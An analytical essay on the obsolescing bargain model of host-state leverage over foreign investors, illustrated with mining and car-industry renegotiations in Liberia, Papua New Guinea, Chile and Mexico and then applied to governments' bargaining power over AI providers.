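The results supported the general idea that relative bargaining power shapes the outcome, but they did not show the steady shift of power toward the host typical of natural resources. Hosts could gain power where technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to a global production network. In industries with changing technology and growing global integration, the bargain became obsolete very slowly, and the companies' power could increase.

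Kobrin compared industries and countries rather than following each agreement from its beginning, so his conclusions about change over time are partly inferred from those differences. Some companies had also arrived before the limits on foreign ownership, including most foreign food processors in Mexico, where a 1973 law set the limit at 49 percent in most cases.

Sushil Vachani's 1995 study, which Eden and colleagues summarise, tracked how American, British and European subsidiaries in India fared in negotiations with the government between 1973 and 1985. He separated success in a single negotiation from the trend over several, because a company might give way once and still protect its position in the long run. Companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better at preventing the bargain from turning against them over time.

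Vachani's result on size does not necessarily contradict Fagre and Wells's, because they measured ownership rather than the trend across negotiations. Neither study supports the idea that a large investment alone puts a company at the government's mercy.

### Cars in Mexico

The creation of Mexico's car industry shows how bargaining power can move in the opposite direction from the one Vernon's model predicts. *Agenda Setting and Bargaining Power* (Bennett and Sharpe, 1979) reconstructs the negotiations of 1960 to 1964, partly from interviews with officials and car executives.

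In 1958 Mexico had eleven firms that mostly assembled cars from imported kits. The government wanted manufacturing rather than assembly, because it would create jobs and demand for steel, glass and other materials. A committee led by the state development bank proposed requiring at least 60 percent of each vehicle's content, by cost, to come from Mexico. It also wanted to admit only three to five manufacturers, with majority Mexican ownership, and to limit the number of models and how often they changed.

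The companies had good reasons to refuse. Mexicans bought only about 65,000 cars and trucks in 1962, too few for efficient production, and a factory would cost far more than an assembly plant. But Ford indicated early that it would manufacture in Mexico under the right conditions, and its rivals did not want to lose the market to it. When the government issued its decree in August 1962, eighteen firms applied. Tax exemptions and the stricter rules in Brazil and Argentina also made the 60 percent requirement easier to accept, and it never became a serious point of dispute.

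The same rivalry defeated the plan to admit only a few manufacturers. Argentina had let in 21, and Mexican officials wanted to avoid dividing their market among so many. No producer objected in principle to a limit, but each feared being left out. The American companies successfully lobbied to keep a fixed number out of the decree.

Bennett and Sharpe conclude from this that researchers who study bargaining only through open conflicts would see Mexico losing on the number of firms and might overlook the larger change, which the companies accepted without contesting it. These researchers would also miss Mexican workers, who had a great deal at stake in the new industry but took no part in the negotiations.

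According to Eden and colleagues, the Mexican government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter. The companies gained power once they had built close relationships with local suppliers and customers. The government also hoped they would bring more technology, which gave it a reason to keep them satisfied.

The bargaining formula can produce this result too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car factory has a joint value of 100. Before entry, the host could get 50 from a rival manufacturer and the firm could earn 20 elsewhere, so the host gets 65. Some years later, the firm could recover only 10 from the factory. But the rivals have gone to other countries and local suppliers would close if the firm left, so the host's fallback has dropped to 10. The host's share falls to 50, even though the firm's investment is sunk.

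Mexico kept setting new terms for car companies after they had arrived, but had more trouble enforcing them. According to Bennett and Sharpe's *Transnational Corporations, Export-Promotion Policies, and U.S.-Mexican Automotive Trade*, a 1969 policy required the companies to gradually offset their imports of parts with exports. The results in 1974 and 1975 were disappointing, and in 1977 the government raised the export requirement significantly. *Transnational corporations and the political economy of export promotion* (Bennett and Sharpe, 1979), another study of this policy, points to the government's difficulty in enforcing sanctions against companies that did not comply.

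### The political bargaining model

By the early 2000s, many scholars of international business considered Vernon's model out of date. Few governments still screened foreign investors at the border, and many competed to attract them. Eden and colleagues proposed the political bargaining model to keep the useful parts of Vernon's model without assuming that everything depended on one entry deal or that the deal would inevitably decline.

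In this model, companies and governments bargain repeatedly over many policies, such as taxes, trade rules and labour law. A company may negotiate alone or lobby with others in its industry. Rival firms, campaign groups and other governments may also take part.

The analysis begins with each side's goals, which may conflict but can also overlap. For example, a government that wants skilled jobs and a company that wants skilled workers both gain from a training programme. The analysis then compares what each side can offer. A resource such as a patent or a large market gives its owner potential bargaining power only to the extent that the other side wants it and cannot get it elsewhere.

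Constraints then limit how much of that power each side can use. A trade agreement may stop the government from favouring local firms, or an earlier contract may tie the company to a particular partner. Eden and colleagues judge the outcome by how close each side comes to its goals, rather than by ownership alone, so both sides can succeed.

The model helps to explain a Canadian case from a 1986 study by Barbara Jenkins. Canada's National Energy Program tried to change the terms for foreign oil companies, but the companies defeated it by moving their drilling rigs abroad, cancelling new investments and getting the US government to support them. Vernon's model might have suggested an easy win for Canada, because oil fields cannot move and Canada had a capable government. However, Canada still needed the companies to look for more oil, even though it controlled the oil in the ground.

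The broader model fits more cases than Vernon's, but its predictions are less definite. After a negotiation, an analyst can nearly always find some goal, resource or constraint that accounts for the result. Vernon's version is easier to prove wrong because it predicts which way power will move and explains why.

Eden and colleagues treat the obsolescing bargain as a rare but useful special case. Vernon thought that the friendly relations between host governments and companies in the 1990s would not last. Eden reports that Vernon, in his 1998 book *In the Hurricane's Eye*, expected governments to keep asking companies, "What have you done for me lately?"

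### Conditions under which a bargain becomes obsolete

Taken together, the model and the tests suggest six conditions to look for.

| Condition | Power tends to shift to the host if | The firm tends to keep or gain power if |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | They are costly, fixed and of little use elsewhere | They are mobile or spread across several countries |
| Technology | It is mature, and local people can learn it or hire others who know it | It keeps changing, and the host depends on the firm for improvements |
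| Future investment | The firm has already spent most of the money | The host still wants new projects from the firm |
| Sales | The host can sell the output without the firm | The output depends on the firm's brand or goes to its own plants abroad |
| Replacement | Local or rival firms could take over | Local suppliers, workers or customers depend on this particular firm |
| Outside constraints | The host is free to change the terms | Treaties, the firm's home government or local allies stand in the way |

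Vernon's theory starts from fixed assets, but these are not enough on their own to make a firm lose bargaining power. A car factory is hard to move, yet its owner may become more powerful after building it. The evidence is most consistent for technology, which mattered in studies by Fagre and Wells, Kobrin, and Vachani that used different data and methods. The evidence on outside constraints comes mainly from individual cases, such as Canada's energy programme, so it is harder to generalise.

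The conditions can also change during a project. A mining company whose original equipment has become easy to operate might offer a new plant that raises the joint value from 100 to 140. If the company could earn 30 by investing the money for the plant in another country instead, its fallback would rise from 10 to 40. With its own fallback still at 20, the host would get 60 instead of 55, but its bargaining position would be weaker, and its share of the total would fall from 55 to 43 percent.

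None of the conditions determines when a government will renegotiate. A government may be able to change a contract but leave it alone for years, until it has a political reason to act, such as the boom in metal prices that preceded the new taxes in Mongolia and Zambia.

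## How did mining states with few experts negotiate?

Vernon's model describes when a foreign company becomes easier to pressure, but a government still has to know what to ask for and whether the company has delivered it. Liberia, Papua New Guinea and Chile each reopened agreements with mining companies that knew far more about the business than their governments did. Liberia borrowed most of its experts, Papua New Guinea borrowed some, and Chile spent more than fifteen years developing its own.

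### Liberia's first contract with Mittal

In 2005 Liberia was two years out of a fourteen-year civil war. The government's revenue that year was about $80 million, and the country had gone more than fifteen years without mains electricity or piped water. In August, three months before elections, a transitional government signed a 25-year agreement with Mittal Steel (later ArcelorMittal) to mine iron ore. The company promised to invest nearly $900 million, the first significant foreign investment in over twenty years.

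The worst clause let Mittal set the transfer price, which is the price at which it planned to sell the ore to other companies in its own group. In *Update on the Renegotiation of the Mineral Development Agreement* (2007), the campaign group Global Witness called this the biggest problem with the deal. Suppose the royalty is 5 percent and a tonne of ore is worth $70. The state should receive $3.50, but if the company charges its own steel mill only $40, the state receives $2. The mine's taxable profit in Liberia also falls, and the difference becomes profit in the country where the mill is.

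Mittal also came to own the country's largest railway and its iron ore port. It paid no income tax for five years and could extend this exemption indefinitely. A stabilisation clause was broad enough to interfere with later laws on the environment and human rights.

Liberian officials seem not to have understood much of this. Natalie Ashworth of Global Witness said they were "horrified" when her organisation explained some of the clauses to them, according to Pacific Standard's *A Flower Grows in West Africa*. She believed they had wanted a good contract but were "outgunned". Corruption is another possible explanation, and better advice would not have helped officials who did not want to use it. The transitional government was notorious for corruption, and a review committee later found that the contract had not complied with Liberian law.

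### The borrowed negotiators

Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a Harvard-educated banker, became president in January 2006 and announced a review of all of Liberia's concessions. Foreign donors had already made the transitional government accept a review of its contracts, so companies could not easily portray hers as an attack on investors. In March her government asked Mittal to stop work. The review committee advised renegotiating rather than cancelling, because cancelling would probably lead to long and expensive arbitration.

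*Getting a Better Deal from the Extractive Sector* (Kaul, Heuty and Norman, 2009) describes the talks in detail. It is close to an official history, because the president's office requested it and her senior legal adviser led the team that wrote it.

Much of the expertise came from the International Senior Lawyers Project, which finds experienced lawyers to work without pay. Two professors and a lawyer working with the project analysed the contract and the government's options. Lawyers at Cravath, a large New York firm, drafted the proposals. One of the professors, Louis Wells of Harvard Business School, had first advised Liberia in the 1960s. He helped bring in Michael Locker, a steel industry consultant who knew how companies price iron ore.

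The advisers prepared documents, estimated the financial effect of each proposal and suggested compromises, but only Liberian ministers and officials spoke in the negotiations. They met ArcelorMittal mostly in New York, where Cravath's lawyers were available and the ministers faced fewer interruptions. Nobody on the Liberian side spoke without the chair's permission. If team members seemed likely to disagree, the chair called a break and they settled their position in another room with the advisers' help. When the company's lawyers asked a question, the Liberians addressed their answer to its managers, to avoid getting stuck on legal details. Sirleaf decided the hardest points herself.

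The argument over ore prices shows why lawyers alone would not have been enough. Locker told Pacific Standard that the company insisted there was no world price for iron ore and no way to compare Liberia's ore with anyone else's. An official who had never worked in the industry might have believed this. With Locker's help, the government got the company to accept the price that two independent firms would have agreed on. The two sides left the exact formula to be settled before the first shipment.

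Under the amended contract of December 2006, Liberia took back the railway and port, ended the tax holiday and received $15 million in advance. Liberian law replaced British law. ArcelorMittal won some concessions too. Liberia normally taxed payments to foreign contractors at 20 percent, but after a late objection from the company, Sirleaf and ArcelorMittal's chairman settled on 6 percent for ten years.

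Kaul and colleagues count about 30 improvements over the original contract. The count is a poor measure of their value, because a larger scholarship fund counts as much as a railway. Locker estimated that the new terms would bring Liberia hundreds of millions of dollars more over the life of the contract, but he had worked for the government, and the amount depends on future ore prices.

Mittal accepted new terms because iron ore prices were rising and it wanted to secure a deposit that others would gladly have taken. The contract's legal faults and the donors' support for the review also made arbitration less attractive. Sunk investment cannot explain the result, because Mittal could have left at little cost. When Sirleaf's government asked to renegotiate, the company had signed less than a year earlier and had not shipped any ore, and the railway and port still needed rebuilding. After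 signing the new contract, Mittal raised its planned investment from $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion, which suggests that the transitional government had given away much more than it needed to.

### Firestone

Firestone had grown rubber in Liberia for nearly 80 years and had about six million trees there, so it stood to lose far more than ArcelorMittal by leaving, which fits Vernon's account of a mature investment. Even so, Kaul and colleagues thought Firestone had little reason to accept changes. Its 2005 contract could run until 2091, and the government badly needed its taxes and its nearly 4,000 jobs. The company's chief negotiator was an outside lawyer who had represented it in Liberia for over thirty years and had written most of the 2005 contract.

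The Liberians found a clause in his text that required the two sides to consult after a "profound change in circumstances", and world rubber prices had doubled since 2005. Rubber experts built a financial model for the government. It indicated that Firestone would recover its investment much sooner than the company had projected and no longer needed such large tax concessions. Liberia had also exempted Firestone from every tax except income tax when rubber prices slumped in 1982, a precedent that could justify higher taxes now that prices had risen.

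Firestone disputed the model but agreed to supply its own figures once the government had signed a strict confidentiality agreement. The talks therefore gave officials information they could not have obtained alone. Firestone's team walked out of the talks in March 2007 when the government questioned whether the 2005 contract was valid, but came back the next day.

The new contract of February 2008 ends in 2041, fifty years earlier than the old one could have. Firestone's income tax rate rose from 25 to 30 percent, and its land rent quadrupled. Firestone also promised to build 2,300 houses for its workers. The price of rubber sold within its own group now follows published prices in Singapore and Malaysia. The government counted nearly 40 improvements. Firestone kept some protection against future tax increases, because the contract caps its taxes at 110 percent of what it would have owed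 under the 2007 tax code.

Local groups had asked for three months to examine the contract. According to Global Witness, the government allowed only two days of public consultation, even though several clauses could harm Liberians in the longer term. Kaul and colleagues write that the legislature ratified the contract after several months of debate, but by their own dates, Sirleaf signed it into law on 31 March, only 38 days after the government and Firestone signed it. Pacific Standard reports that each house of the legislature spent one day on the contract.

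The government kept the negotiations secret because it thought a public dispute would make agreement harder. It may have been right, but the secrecy meant the plantation's workers and neighbours had no formal chance to comment while the terms were still open.

### Could Liberia enforce the new terms?

In her foreword to the account by Kaul and colleagues, Sirleaf named compliance as the next challenge. Kaul and colleagues recommended a stronger bureau to monitor concessions, but left how it should work to "a separate study". Ashworth doubted that the government could hold the companies to their promises. The contract might require an environmental assessment, she said, but the environmental agency had no computers and its staff had received hardly any training in twenty years.

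The ArcelorMittal contract made monitoring harder. Global Witness pointed out that it still restricted unannounced inspections and contained a strict confidentiality clause, although the government published it.

Volunteers are better suited to negotiation than to monitoring. The talks with ArcelorMittal took four months, but someone has to check the company's accounts for 25 years. Kaul and colleagues also warned that Liberia could not repeat the method for every contract, because it took so much of the president's time and relied on some of America's best law firms. Those firms usually want companies like ArcelorMittal as paying clients, so a government cannot count on their help.

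### The ore-price formula

Liberia's tax authority later became better at checking the price of ore. Shay, Steel and colleagues, in *Negotiating a royalty pricing agreement*, explain how it renegotiated the formula for the country's largest iron ore mine. The government and the company had already agreed to replace the company's own invoices with a benchmark from Platts, a firm that publishes commodity prices. The calculation works backwards from the price in China:

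price at the Liberian port = benchmark price in China ± adjustment for quality − cost of shipping

In a hypothetical example, a benchmark price of $100 a tonne, minus $5 for impurities and $25 for shipping, gives $70. A 5 percent royalty on four million tonnes would then be $14 million. If the company could instead invoice its own mills at $40 a tonne, the royalty would be $8 million.

An official can do this calculation from public data, without seeing the company's sales contracts. Someone still has to measure the ore's weight and iron content, because a company could also reduce its royalty by understating either.

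The formula became outdated within a few years. The company began mining at another site, but the formula still referred to a lower-quality ore than the one found there. The industry had also moved from annual contracts to prices that followed the daily market. As a result, Liberia was collecting too little revenue. The tax authority discovered this through its own price monitoring and looked for help.

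From 2018 the government worked with an economist supported by CONNEX, a unit that helps developing countries negotiate complex contracts, and with volunteer lawyers from the British branch of the International Senior Lawyers Project. The economist estimated what each possible compromise would be worth, and the lawyers used the estimates to decide what to propose and what to refuse. In January 2020 the two sides adopted a Platts price index for ore containing 62 percent iron, with published adjustments for impurities that had recently become available. They did not change the tax rates, so the agreement did not conflict with the company's protection against new taxes.

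Shay and colleagues estimate that the new formula will raise the government's revenue by 14 to 24 percent over 2017–2026. Some of them advised Liberia on the deal. Much of the increase restores income that the old formula was supposed to bring in. Still, this was progress since 2008, because this time the tax authority noticed the problem itself and needed outside help only to solve it.

Iron ore has a public price because many unrelated companies buy and sell it. Frontier AI models have public scores for abilities such as coding, but nobody publishes a trusted weekly figure for how often they give dangerous answers in Amharic.

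### Bougainville's first agreement

Papua New Guinea inherited its copper agreement from the Australian colonial administration, which in 1967 allowed Bougainville Copper to mine a huge deposit at Panguna, on the island of Bougainville. The company would pay no tax for its first three years of production, and a fifth of its mining income was exempt for the life of the mine.

Australia had officials who understood and disliked these terms. *Letter, Mawby to Barnes*, written on the company's behalf, told the Australian government that the tax holiday and the exemption were vital if the mine was to go ahead. *Submission, Gutman to Barnes* reports that the Treasury objected in principle to writing tax law for a single taxpayer and preferred a sliding-scale royalty. The Treasury also worried that a tax holiday would set a bad precedent for Australia, but the company still got one.

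The administration knew much less about the people living on the land. Regan describes in *Bougainville* how patrol officers walked the boundaries of 829 blocks of land with local communities. The company's parent wanted this finished quickly, so the officers had no time to record who belonged to the families that owned each block. A commission then registered about 440 "customary heads" to receive payments on behalf of several thousand relatives. Local custom had no such role, and nobody had rules for sharing cash. Some heads shared the money fairly, but others favoured particular relatives or kept it.

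### The 1974 renegotiation

The mine began production in 1972. It made $158 million in profits in its first year, of which the government received $34.6 million, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Bougainville Copper will get 15 p.c. return*. The government had spent about $42 million on roads and other services for the project and $26 million on a fifth of the company's shares, according to Paliwala's *The Bougainville Agreement*.

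This was close to Vernon's standard case, and the company had borrowed hundreds of millions of dollars to build the mine. When the government asked for new terms in 1974, company officials replied that "a deal is a deal". They later accepted that the state should receive more, but only if it bought more shares. Chief Minister Michael Somare instead wanted tax revenue, which the government would not have to pay for.

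As Paliwala, a law lecturer at the University of Papua New Guinea, explained, the government did not depend entirely on the company's consent. The local legislature had passed the agreement as part of a statute, which gave it the force of law but also meant the legislature could change it. If it did, the company might claim compensation under international law. Some leading politicians wanted to scrap the agreement, which probably made Somare's demands look moderate.

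Much less is known about Papua New Guinea's advisers than about Liberia's. Wesley-Smith's *The Non-Review of the Bougainville Copper Agreement* mentions in passing that at least one overseas expert took part. Somare said his team had stayed in control and had mostly discussed its own proposals rather than the company's.

After six months of talks, the company gave up its tax holiday and its exemption. It agreed to pay the ordinary company tax rate of one-third on annual profits up to $87.2 million, an amount chosen to give it a 15 percent return on its investment, and 70 percent on anything above that. On a profit of $187.2 million, the tax would be about $99 million. If the profit halved, the tax would fall by about two-thirds, to about $34 million. The government's share therefore rose and fell with the copper price without new negotiations.

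Wesley-Smith reports that the new terms moved about 65 million kina from the company to the government in 1974 alone. Cooper (2021) notes that the World Bank later called the agreement "fair to investors and beneficial to the country".

A tax on profits is harder to monitor than a royalty on a published price, because the company can reduce its profits by overpaying its affiliates for services. Papua New Guinea's finance department watched for this and was evidently reading Bougainville Copper's accounts. It noticed that the company's payments to affiliates for management and administration had reached K3.2 million in 1980, up from a previous high of K1.9 million, though these were small sums for such a large mine.

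The government paid less attention to the damage around the mine, although the new agreement gave it control over pollution. When someone suggested a pipeline to carry mine waste past a badly polluted river, one official asked, "as the area is already a mess, what is gained?"

### The reviews that nobody finished

Under the 1974 agreement, the government and the company had to meet every seven years to discuss whether it was working fairly for both, but they did not have to agree on anything.

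In September 1980, the company sent its list of topics for the first review. It mainly wanted permission to explore for more copper on the island, because its best ore was running out. The national government took a year to reply with its own list. The two sides had few serious disagreements, and Wesley-Smith thinks they could have settled them quickly.

The provincial government of Bougainville stood in the way of an agreement. It wanted part of the mine's taxes, shares in the company and an increase in the royalty, most of which it already received, from 1.25 to 5 percent. Its officials planned to withhold their support for new exploration until they got all three. The national government offered some shares and extra money for development, but rejected the main demands. In 1981 protesters blocked the mine for four days. The company withdrew from the talks soon afterwards, hoping the two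 governments would settle their dispute. The national government halted the talks in May 1982 and lost power after elections the next month.

The second review never began. The company was ready in late 1987, but the national government did not appoint a negotiating team until a year later, after violence had broken out at the mine.

The people living around the mine had no direct part in the first review. In early 1981 they told provincial officials that they would accept further mining only in return for 30 percent of its revenue, as well as roads, schools and health services. Wesley-Smith found no evidence that anyone pursued these demands before the talks collapsed. He disagrees with the politicians and historians who have called the failed reviews a missed chance to prevent the later conflict, because the review was mainly about expanding the mine, and expansion could have made the local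 people angrier.

Regan shows how the mine's cash revenues were divided between 1972 and 1989:

| Recipient | Kina (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National government | 1,078 | 61% |
| Private investors | 577 | 33% |
| Provincial government | 75 | 4% |
| Local landowners | 24 | 1% |

By Vernon's standard, the national government had done well, because it received nearly twice as much as the investors. The landowners received about one kina in every 73, though they had lost gardens, rivers and whole villages to the mine.

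In late 1988 a group led by Francis Ona, a landowner who worked at the mine, stole explosives from the company and began destroying the pylons that carried its electricity. Police squads responded with indiscriminate violence. The mine closed in May 1989, and the fighting grew into a war that lasted until 1997.

Regan argues, contrary to most published accounts, that Ona and his allies wanted better terms rather than the mine's permanent closure. In his view, their demands for jobs, contracts and half the profits made sense only if the mine kept running. In December 1988 Ona agreed to let it reopen after the deputy prime minister promised to renegotiate the agreement and withdraw the police squads. As Ona's party left the signing, the police arrested some of the landowners' representatives, against the deputy prime minister's orders. Regan relies partly on conversations with participants,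 some of them many years later, and Ona had also demanded an impossible K10 billion in compensation. But if Regan is right, even a late renegotiation might have worked had the government kept its side of the deal.

### How Chile learned the copper business

Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, ran Chile's largest copper mines. Moran's study, which described the learning curve in Vernon's model, traces how Chile tried to understand the companies and then control them.

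Chile learned partly through an expensive experiment. In the early 1950s its central bank took over the sale of the country's copper and held out for a high price, and unsold metal piled up when demand weakened. In 1955 the government ended the experiment and created a copper department to monitor the companies' production, costs and sales. Chileans also rose to technical and managerial posts in the mines. In 1966 Chile began to price its exports by the London Metal Exchange, a public market, instead of the lower price set by the American producers.

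Kennecott prepared for the possibility that Chile would eventually nationalise its mine, El Teniente. In 1967 it sold the state 51 percent of the mine for $80 million and lent the money back to pay for an expansion. The US government insured the loan, and the Chilean state guaranteed it under New York law. Kennecott also raised money from European banks and a Japanese company against future copper sales. Any Chilean government that seized the mine without paying would therefore be in dispute with Kennecott, the US government, and foreign lenders and customers. Anaconda resisted selling a majority of its main mines until 1969 and had no comparable protection.

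Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the mines in 1971. President Salvador Allende deducted what he considered excess profits from earlier years, which left neither company any compensation for its remaining shares in the large mines. But his government agreed to repay Kennecott most of the guaranteed loan, while it stopped paying Anaconda for the shares the state had bought in 1969. Both companies faced the same government and law, so the difference came from how Kennecott had financed its mine. After the coup of 1973, the military government reached settlements with both.

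Chile could keep the mines running after the Americans left because it had spent years training people to run them. Liberia could not have done the same with its borrowed lawyers. But Chile's expertise did not cancel the guarantees it had already signed, and Kennecott had used those years to make itself harder to expropriate.

### New governments and high prices

A sceptic could argue that the experts mattered little, and that these states won because a new government arrived when prices were high.

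| Negotiation | Government | Commodity price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bougainville, 1974 | Newly self-governing | Copper high | Much higher taxes |
| Bougainville review, 1981–82 | In office since 1980 | Copper falling | No agreement |
| ArcelorMittal, 2006 | New president | Iron ore rising | About 30 improvements |
| Firestone, 2007–08 | Same president | Rubber had doubled since 2005 | Nearly 40 improvements |
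| Liberian ore formula, 2018–20 | New president, but the tax authority began the review | Not the reason for the change | 14–24% more revenue (estimate) |

High prices helped because they left more money to divide and gave the companies a stronger reason to stay. Liberia's case against Firestone relied on the higher price of rubber, although Kaul and colleagues say the country was not mainly trying to capture windfall profits. A new government also finds it easier to attack a contract it did not sign. Sirleaf could blame a corrupt transitional government, and Somare could blame a colonial one.

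The advantages of a new government and a commodity boom were not enough on their own. Liberia's review committee recommended renegotiating fourteen contracts, all from the same transitional government. In 2008, during the boom, only the ArcelorMittal and Firestone renegotiations were clearly finished. Five oil contracts were at various stages, and Kaul and colleagues could not find out what had happened to the others. The two completed agreements also covered the country's largest concessions and had most of the president's attention, so expertise was not the only difference between them and the rest.

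The ore formula is the best evidence that a state can improve its terms in more ordinary times. Liberia got a new president in January 2018, but the process started when tax officials compared the company's payments with published prices. They gained less than Sirleaf did, but they didn't need a boom or a threat to cancel the contract.

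## Does leverage over an AI provider rise or fall after market entry?

With most AI services, power is more likely to move toward the provider after market entry, because the host country's own ministries and businesses make the investments that are hard to recover. Vernon expected power to move toward the host state once a company had invested. The mining companies in Liberia, Papua New Guinea and Chile could not take the ore with them if they left, but an AI provider that serves those countries from servers abroad can leave by switching off access, and the government may find nothing left to tax or seize.

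### The World Bank's argument about data centres

The World Bank's 2026 report applies Vernon's model to AI. Data centres and chip factories require large investments in one place, and a company that has built them cannot easily relocate. The World Bank therefore expects bargaining power to shift to the host government. The government could then raise a preferential tax rate, renegotiate access to land or electricity, require companies to keep data in the country or, in the extreme case, expropriate the site.

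Governments are already offering entry terms that tend to look too generous later. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and discounted electricity. Companies know that a future government may want to withdraw these benefits, and the World Bank warns that companies may respond by making shorter commitments, transferring fewer skills and creating less value locally. This hold-up problem also discouraged investment in mines.

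The argument applies less well to the model than to the building it runs in. The owner can ship the chips elsewhere, but not the walls, the cooling system or the power connection. The owner may also be a cloud or telecoms company that rents computing power to several tenants, including the AI provider. If Kenya doubled the electricity price for such a site, the owner would suffer, but the provider could run the same model from South Africa or Europe. The government could make the owner admit inspectors or keep security logs, but the owner could not change how its tenant's model answers questions.

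The home state also keeps its control when a provider has a local site. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models in June 2026 came after officials had reportedly found ways round their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Two weeks later, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (South China Morning Post, 2026, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). The order covered all foreign nationals, so a host government with a large data centre had no better claim to the models than one without.

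Many states have no such site to bargain with. *Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets*, by IFC, the World Bank Group's private-investment arm, describes only sporadic projects in sub-Saharan Africa, although investment is increasing in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria.

Building a data centre to gain leverage could also backfire. If protesters block a private project, the developer can move to another country. The World Bank points out that a government cannot move its project abroad once it has presented a national data centre as a matter of sovereignty. It has to bear the public anger and the cost of delays, on top of the money it has already spent. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, said in *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that developing economies do not need large models or big data centres to benefit from AI.

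### Vernon's conditions in the four forms of deployment

A data centre is only one way for an AI model to enter a country, so the table applies the conditions from Vernon's model and its later tests to all four forms of deployment.

| | Consumer app | Developer interface | Government service | Local data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's sunk investment | Advertising and translation | Almost none | Some custom work | Building and power supply, if the provider owns them |
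| Provider's mobility | High | High | High, unless the contract requires notice | Low for the building, high for the model |
| What the host learns | How people use the product | How to build products on a model | How to run and check the service, if its own staff do the work | How to operate the site |
| Rival suppliers after entry | Easy for most users to try | Available, but local firms must adapt their software | Available, but hard to move to without the service's records | Available for the model, scarce for the site |
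| Likely shift in power | Small | Toward the provider | Toward the provider | Toward the host, but mainly over the site's owner |

The pace of technical change favours the provider in every column. Kobrin's study of manufacturing found that bargains became obsolete very slowly, if at all, where technology kept changing, and AI technology changes every few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was available in June 2026, a better version had arrived by September, and a third led the field by early December. Officials who had spent the summer learning the first version's quirks would have had to recheck much of their work.

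Host learning also has different results in mining and AI. Chile's engineers eventually learned to run the copper mines without the Americans. Civil servants who operate a benefits chatbot learn to write its instructions, connect it to records and spot bad answers, but not to train a frontier model. Their ministry still gains bargaining power if they know how to move the service to another model, which takes much less skill than training one.

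India keeps the advantage of its market size after entry, even if the provider owns no property there.

### A service with no local assets

Under the bargaining formula, a state can lose leverage to a provider that has invested nothing in the country. As an illustration, suppose a ministry wants a foreign provider's model to help process benefit claims, and the service has a joint value of 100. The provider could earn 20 by using its engineers and computing power for other customers. Before adoption, the ministry could get 40 from another supplier or from its existing clerks.

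| | Before adoption | Agencies depend on the service | Agencies can still switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint value | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Provider's fallback | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| State's fallback | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Value left to split | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| State's share | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| Provider's share | 40 | 60 | 45 |

At first, the state gets its fallback of 40 plus half of the remaining 40, for a total of 60. A few years later, the ministry has moved its clerks to other jobs, and only the provider's system can read the records of past decisions. If the service stopped, people would not receive their benefits. The state's fallback is now 0, so its share drops to 40, although the service is worth as much as before and the provider has gained no new legal rights.

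A state's leverage over an AI provider falls after market entry, whereas in the earlier mining example it rose, because the company's fallback became much worse once the mine was built. The AI provider's fallback never changes. Its case is closer to the Mexican car industry, where local suppliers came to depend on the foreign manufacturers.

If a second supplier and portable data keep the state's fallback at 30, its share is 55. The ability to switch is therefore worth 15 to the state, even if it never switches. The state should be willing to spend up to that amount on keeping a second supplier ready and its data portable.

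A ministry might use its stronger position before adoption to get non-monetary benefits, such as safety tests in the national language, prompt incident reports or a promise not to change the model without warning. If it waits until agencies depend on the service, it may have to choose between these commitments and a lower price.

### How agencies become dependent

The World Bank considers switching costs throughout the AI industry high enough that a company does not have to threaten to leave to influence regulators. Officials know it could leave, and may soften a rule in advance. Some officials also rely on the companies they regulate to explain the technology's capabilities and risks.

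Dependence can begin before anyone signs a formal contract. A provider may offer a cheap pilot, or a foreign donor may pay for a package that includes a particular model. Staff then connect the model to other systems, adjust its settings, and build up a history of questions, answers and corrections. Government purchasing rules don't normally cover any of this. By the time the ministry asks for bids, the World Bank writes, the vendor has been chosen "in all but name".

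The World Bank calls this accumulated history "context". For a benefits service, it might include thousands of corrections clerks made to the model's reading of a local land document. If the provider keeps these corrections, a new supplier has to start without them and will probably repeat old mistakes.

Governments often make this worse by paying for a large launch and then underfunding maintenance. The contractors leave and take their knowledge with them. The World Bank recommends that governments keep a small permanent team that owns the service throughout its life and gives vendors smaller contracts, which are easier to transfer.

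Evidence from private software developers suggests that switching can be easier than this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that half of the developers surveyed used both open and closed models. It also has data from OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests to many models. Google's models led OpenRouter's weekly request count for 51 weeks, until models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, overtook them on 3 August 2026.

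OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models, so their behavior is a poor guide to how ministries will behave. A programmer can switch providers by changing a line or two of code, but a ministry also has to transfer its records, retrain staff and make sure that the new model does not wrongly refuse people their benefits.

That last check is difficult for many governments. In the World Bank's survey, 80 percent of low- and lower-middle-income countries had either no way to evaluate how well their AI systems performed or only basic measures, such as usage statistics. The sample was only 24 countries. If a ministry cannot tell whether a replacement works, having many alternative suppliers gives it less of a fallback.

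### What a provider stands to lose

The worked example assumes that a provider loses nothing beyond the contract by leaving. In practice, it might also lose users, future revenue, its reputation and access to local data.

*Southeast Asia's costly AI bargain with US tech giants* (Azeez, 2026) describes how much American providers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta can gain by entering markets through their deals with telecoms companies in India and Southeast Asia. He calculates that these deals offer the providers access to nearly a billion consumers and to local payment and identity systems, in exchange for 6 to 18 months of free use for the region's people. The article is an opinion piece by a critic of private ownership of AI, and free access is not the only benefit to users. But if he is right about the scale, the providers have a strong interest in keeping these partnerships.

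The free period also affects when a regulator has leverage. During it, a provider spends money to attract people who pay nothing, and it cannot recover that money if it leaves early. Once the period ends, the provider can start to earn the money back, but by then customers may have built habits and stored years of conversations in the app. A regulator would probably do better to make its demands before the offer begins than after people have come to rely on the app.

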